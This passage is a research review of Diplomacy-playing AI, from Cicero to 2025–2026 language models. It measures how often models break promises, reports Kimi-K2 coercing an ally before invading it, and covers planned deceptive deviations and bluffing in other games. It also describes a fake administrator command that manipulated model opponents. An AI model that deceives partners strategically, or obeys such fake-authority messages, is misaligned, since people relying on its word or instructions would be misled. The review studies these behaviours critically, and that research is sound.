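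Diplodocus provides further evidence that tactics mattered, since it beat nearly everyone in a tournament without messages. In the league, Cicero scored twice as much as its opponents while coordinating less than they did, so it is very unlikely to have succeeded by being the best ally.

One argument for the importance of alliances is that tactics alone can't protect a strong player. Seven players begin with nearly equal forces, and if a strong player's neighbours distrust it, several of them are likely to attack together. Cicero's talks raised the number of supports per game that changed a result, from 1.1 to 1.5, and even a few such moves can decide who gets an extra unit early on. Zijlstra's account of partners who accepted Cicero's apologies and the developers' impression that it did better when it worked with allies over the long term also suggest that alliances helped, though both come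 from people who helped build Cicero.

Li and colleagues found that in human games, players who went on to win used more negotiation tactics than those who lost, even among players with the same number of supply centers. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the wins, and Cicero may not have gained as much from them as a person would.

The two explanations also overlap, because the same value function judged both a tactical gain and the danger of making an enemy. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used it to detect lies. For a proposal from Germany to England, their method calculates three things:

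- how much England would gain by accepting if Germany kept its word
- how much worse off England would be if it accepted and Germany broke its word
- how much Germany would gain if England accepted and Germany followed its real plan.

A classifier then combines these numbers with the text of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of them lies, it caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into moves. A language model asked to judge the same 1,000 messages flagged almost half of them. On a much larger collection of games supplied by Meta, 73% of the messages that the classifier flagged were deceptive.

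The value function does not take messages as input, but its predictions helped detect when a friendly offer was deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test the predictions without the message text, so how much the predictions contributed is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that Cicero's planner contained useful information about when a partner would be tempted to cheat. Judging that temptation is part of choosing allies well, and in a sense it is also part of tactics.

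Cicero's moves probably explain more of its score than its diplomacy does. The direct test would be to have people play against the same planner with and without its ability to talk. The Maryland team planned a small version of this, five to ten games with people in which Cicero could send only messages about moves, but it appears not to have published any results. Apparently no one has used the released league games to follow Cicero's alliances from beginning to end either, so it is unknown how often Cicero passed up a profitable stab and whether it gained by doing so.

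## Language models as Diplomacy players, 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, now play Diplomacy without Cicero's planner, value function or anchor policy. A single model reads a description of the game, writes the messages and picks the orders, so any patience in its play must come from its general training or its instructions. Unlike Cicero's planner, it can read its own notes on what it has promised.

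Every, the online publication that hosted some of these games in 2025, described certain models as master manipulators and others as "true pacifists" in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*. A model might play peacefully because it expects to benefit from peace, because its training made it honest, or because it fails to notice that a neighbour is undefended. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) went beyond such impressions and counted broken promises.

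### What a model reads and writes each turn

Duffy and colleagues built a harness, the software that connects the models to the game. It turns the board into text that lists, for each of a player's units, the neighbouring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centers to capture. On each movement turn, a model goes through these steps:

1. It reads the position, past orders and their results, its own goals and its private diary. It also reads its rating of each other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally.
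2. It writes messages to any of the other players, or to all of them at once. In the main tests there were three rounds of messages per turn.
3. It summarises the talks for its own later use and updates its ratings. It has to list the moves it agreed to and state whether it intends to make them.
4. It chooses its orders with the help of these notes.

The instructions for the summary warn the model that it won't see the full negotiation when it chooses its orders. If England promises Germany that it will stay out of Denmark but doesn't record this in its summary, it could break the promise without meaning to. If England writes in its summary that it won't keep the promise, that is good evidence of a lie. The dispute over Cicero's promise about Belgium lacks this kind of evidence.

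The instructions also encourage the models to attack by setting world domination as the goal, making 18 centers the only acceptable result, and directing each player to expand aggressively. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a loyal ally can do well in second place, but a model that follows these instructions literally has no reason to value finishing second.

The wording of prompts made a large difference to play. With a series of more aggressive prompts, Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, went from telling units to stay put in 58.9% of its orders to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, a similar model, won nine of ten games as France, up from three. One of the prompts told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second, so a model's apparent character as an ally may come partly from its prompt.

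### How often the models broke promises

Duffy and colleagues tracked four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o read France's messages and picked out promises, including implicit ones that began with phrases like "Let's". If it found several, it kept the one it was most confident about. Another copy compared the promise with France's next orders. Attacking the partner, supporting someone else's attack, or failing to give promised help counted as a breach.

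| Model | Non-aggression or protection | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The table shows the share of promises broken. The two approximate totals weight each rate by how often the model made that kind of promise.

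Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the fewest promises, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke the most. Promises about joint attacks, which every model tended to break, made up 48% of Kimi-K2's promises and 25% of Gemini's. Even with Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would have broken about 48% of them. Nearly all of the remaining gap between the two models comes from broken promises of peace and neutrality, which are the closest thing in these data to a stab.

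Duffy and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its betrayal rate, but they were unlikely to find one with only four models. Keeping more promises didn't clearly hurt Gemini's results. In a separate test of 20 games per model, Gemini's game score averaged 39.5 and Kimi-K2's averaged 40.6, a difference well within the margins of error.

These rates can't be compared with the much lower ones from the University of Maryland's games with Cicero, because those are shares of all messages, including the many that contained no promise. Nobody seems to have run the GPT-4o judges on human games, so it is unknown whether people would score 10% or 50% on this test.

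The judges' reliability is also uncertain. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three randomness settings, and the three versions agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.5, because guessing at the same overall rates would have produced about 68% agreement. All three versions were the same model, so a shared misreading would have counted as agreement.

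### Treachery or clumsiness

All four models kept most of their promises of peace and neutrality but broke most of their promises of support or joint attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would limit their strategy and break the ones that would limit it most.

A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep than promises of neutrality. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, and weaker models often leave more than half of their units where they are. To keep a promise of support, the model has to write an order that matches its partner's move exactly. The harness gave each model a list of possible orders, but the list left out support for other players' units, and the model was instructed to work those orders out. The models rarely ordered support, and many of the support orders they did write were invalid. Many of the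 broken promises of support may therefore be due to invalid orders or orders omitted by mistake.

A breach of a peace promise is harder to explain this way, because the model has to order an attack, but it may still have lost track of the promise. Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2, as France, threatened Italy with war unless it pulled back two armies. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France asked, but France invaded a year and a half later. Duffy and colleagues call this calculated aggression, but the diary entry they quote only explains why an attack on Rome would be useful. It doesn't mention the agreement, so it doesn't show whether Kimi-K2 broke its promise deliberately or had lost track of it.

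The same game shows that the measure can miss later betrayals, because the judge checked only the orders that directly followed a promise. If France moved its army that autumn as promised, the promise would count as kept, and the invasion three turns later would not count against it. A model could therefore score well by keeping every short-term promise, even if it eventually turned on each of its allies.

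### Did promises hold o3 back?

Duffy and colleagues also examined whether good relations with other players could hurt a model's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed on better terms with the other players than Kimi-K2 did, even when it had a large army, yet it scored only 0.65 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspected that o3 was reluctant to take territory from friendly players. When they ran the same test without messages, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They took this as a sign that o3 plays better when it has no agreements to keep.

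That would be striking, because it would mean that o3 kept its word to its own disadvantage. But o3's lead would also shrink if talking helped Kimi-K2 more than it helped o3. Kimi-K2 was good at threatening weak opponents into concessions, as it did with Italy, and all six opponents in this test were copies of Devstral-Small. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing each model's score with and without messages, and checking whether o3 passed up captures from its allies.

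### How the models' messages differ from people's

Li and colleagues linked friendly messages to gains in human games, and also compared people with three small language models. They used a model to sort messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, complimenting, reassuring and sharing personal thoughts. The human data came from 4,000 webDiplomacy games that the site's administrator had selected for their experienced players. The researchers checked the model's labels against 128 messages from a smaller collection that three of them had labelled by hand.

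They then took 1,000 negotiations from the human games, gave a model one player's seat and had it reply to the partner's last message. For each model they averaged how often each tactic appeared per sentence. This gave a list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{m}$, to compare with the human list, $\mathbf{h}$. One of their measures of distance was

$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

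which is zero if the model uses the tactics in the same proportions as people do, even if it uses all of them more or less often.

Of the three models, Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, came closest to people. A small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from them, and it differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information. None of the models matched people in offering reassurance or expressing personal thoughts.

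It isn't clear that more reassurance would help. Reassurance was positively correlated with gains in the simple correlations, but in a regression that controlled for message length, its coefficient was negative (-0.25), while rapport's was positive (0.51). Players may reassure a partner most when the partner has good reason to worry.

Li and colleagues also noticed that people often hedge, revisit old agreements and admit that they are undecided, while the models mostly state firm plans. This could inflate a model's rate of broken promises, because announcing support for Belgium makes a promise that can be broken, while saying that one might support it promises little.

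Fine-tuning the models on human messages brought their mix of tactics closer to people's and made their commitments more definite. The training messages came from 18,420 turns of dialogue in phases when the player was gaining centers. A player who stabs an ally also gains centers, so the selection probably included friendly messages to people who were about to lose centers. Meta's team had tried to filter out likely lies when it labelled messages with plans for Cicero, but Li and colleagues describe no such step. Their models never submitted orders, so the study can't show whether a model that writes more like a person also keeps its word more often.

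### Was the breach planned?

Several studies from 2026 used other games to look at intentions more directly. *When Agents Lie* had three leading models play six repeated games of ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model's action didn't match its announcement, its private plan had usually included the deviation. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true more than 90% of the time.

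Meta's developers defended Cicero by saying that it broke its word because of late changes of mind, but these models seldom did so for that reason. However, the same model was perfectly honest in some of the games and broke its word almost every time in others. A betrayal rate from Diplomacy therefore applies to a model in that game, with that prompt, and may not predict much about how it would behave elsewhere.

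Asking a model for a private plan before a public statement may also encourage it to plan a lie. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave copies of GPT-5.4 a resource-gathering task, let them talk freely, and did not mention strategy or deception. They classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when all the agents had compatible goals and 21.65% when the agents were competing. Agents with compatible goals have the least to gain from misleading each other, so a high rate of deceptive messages is poor evidence of self-interested scheming.

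Forgetting is also hard to rule out. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models fought two-player wars in which they could see only part of the map. They announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of the silos they built. This looks like concealment, but *Age of LLM* acknowledges that the models may sometimes have forgotten to mention a silo. Mirakhor (2026) approached the problem by questioning models about their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. If a liar wins but the false statement didn't change the other players' beliefs, something else must have led to the win.

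Newer models can deceive when a game requires it. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team has to bluff to survive. Patel describes brilliant joint schemes, but also weaknesses in long-term strategy. The game assigns players to teams, so it tests whether models can deceive, but not whether they would refrain from attacking a Diplomacy ally when they could gain from it.

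### Models are not people

Games among models also don't show how people would respond. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. But a command posing as an administrator's, which ordered the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege", improved relations in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies. A human player would dismiss such a message. A model that learned how to treat partners by playing opponents like these would be badly prepared for people, much as DORA was after playing only copies of itself.

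Models can even accept promises that are worthless to them. In another game, o3 had nearly eliminated Kimi-K2 and offered it an honourable exit if it disbanded its last fleet, adding that Kimi-K2 would be "not pestered in any future games". Kimi-K2 agreed and passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gift. The promise depended on reputation carrying over between games, but the harness gives the models no memory of earlier games.

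### A test that could separate the explanations

Suppose England has promised Germany it would stay out of Denmark, Denmark is empty, and the model playing England keeps the promise. A researcher could replay this turn many times, changing one detail at a time.

| Change | If the model was looking ahead | If it was trained to be honest | If it overlooked the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends after this turn | Stabs more often | Little change | Little change |
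| Germany is too weak to retaliate | Stabs more often | Little change | Little change |
| The prompt points out that Denmark is empty | Little change | Little change | Stabs more often |
| England never made the promise | Attacks a little more often | Attacks much more often | Little change |

A model that looks ahead might attack a little more often without the promise, because it may expect Germany to resent a lie more than a plain attack. Some of these changes have a precedent. According to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*, researchers running a tournament of repeated games told models in each round how likely the game was to continue, and the models reacted in different ways.

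The test would also need a better record of promises. The AI company Softmax runs a version of Diplomacy in which players can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as keeping the peace or staying out of a province. The program checks these pledges against the orders and records every breach as a stab, so no judge has to interpret the messages. A fair test would also list the possible support orders for other players' units, so that models can help those players.

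Duffy and colleagues have a method for replaying a single turn, and they put the cost of 120 replays at less than $10. With 120 replays of each version, a test could reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in how often England attacks. Smaller differences would need more replays. To find out whether keeping the promise was wise, researchers would have to let the games continue for several more game years, with people playing Germany.
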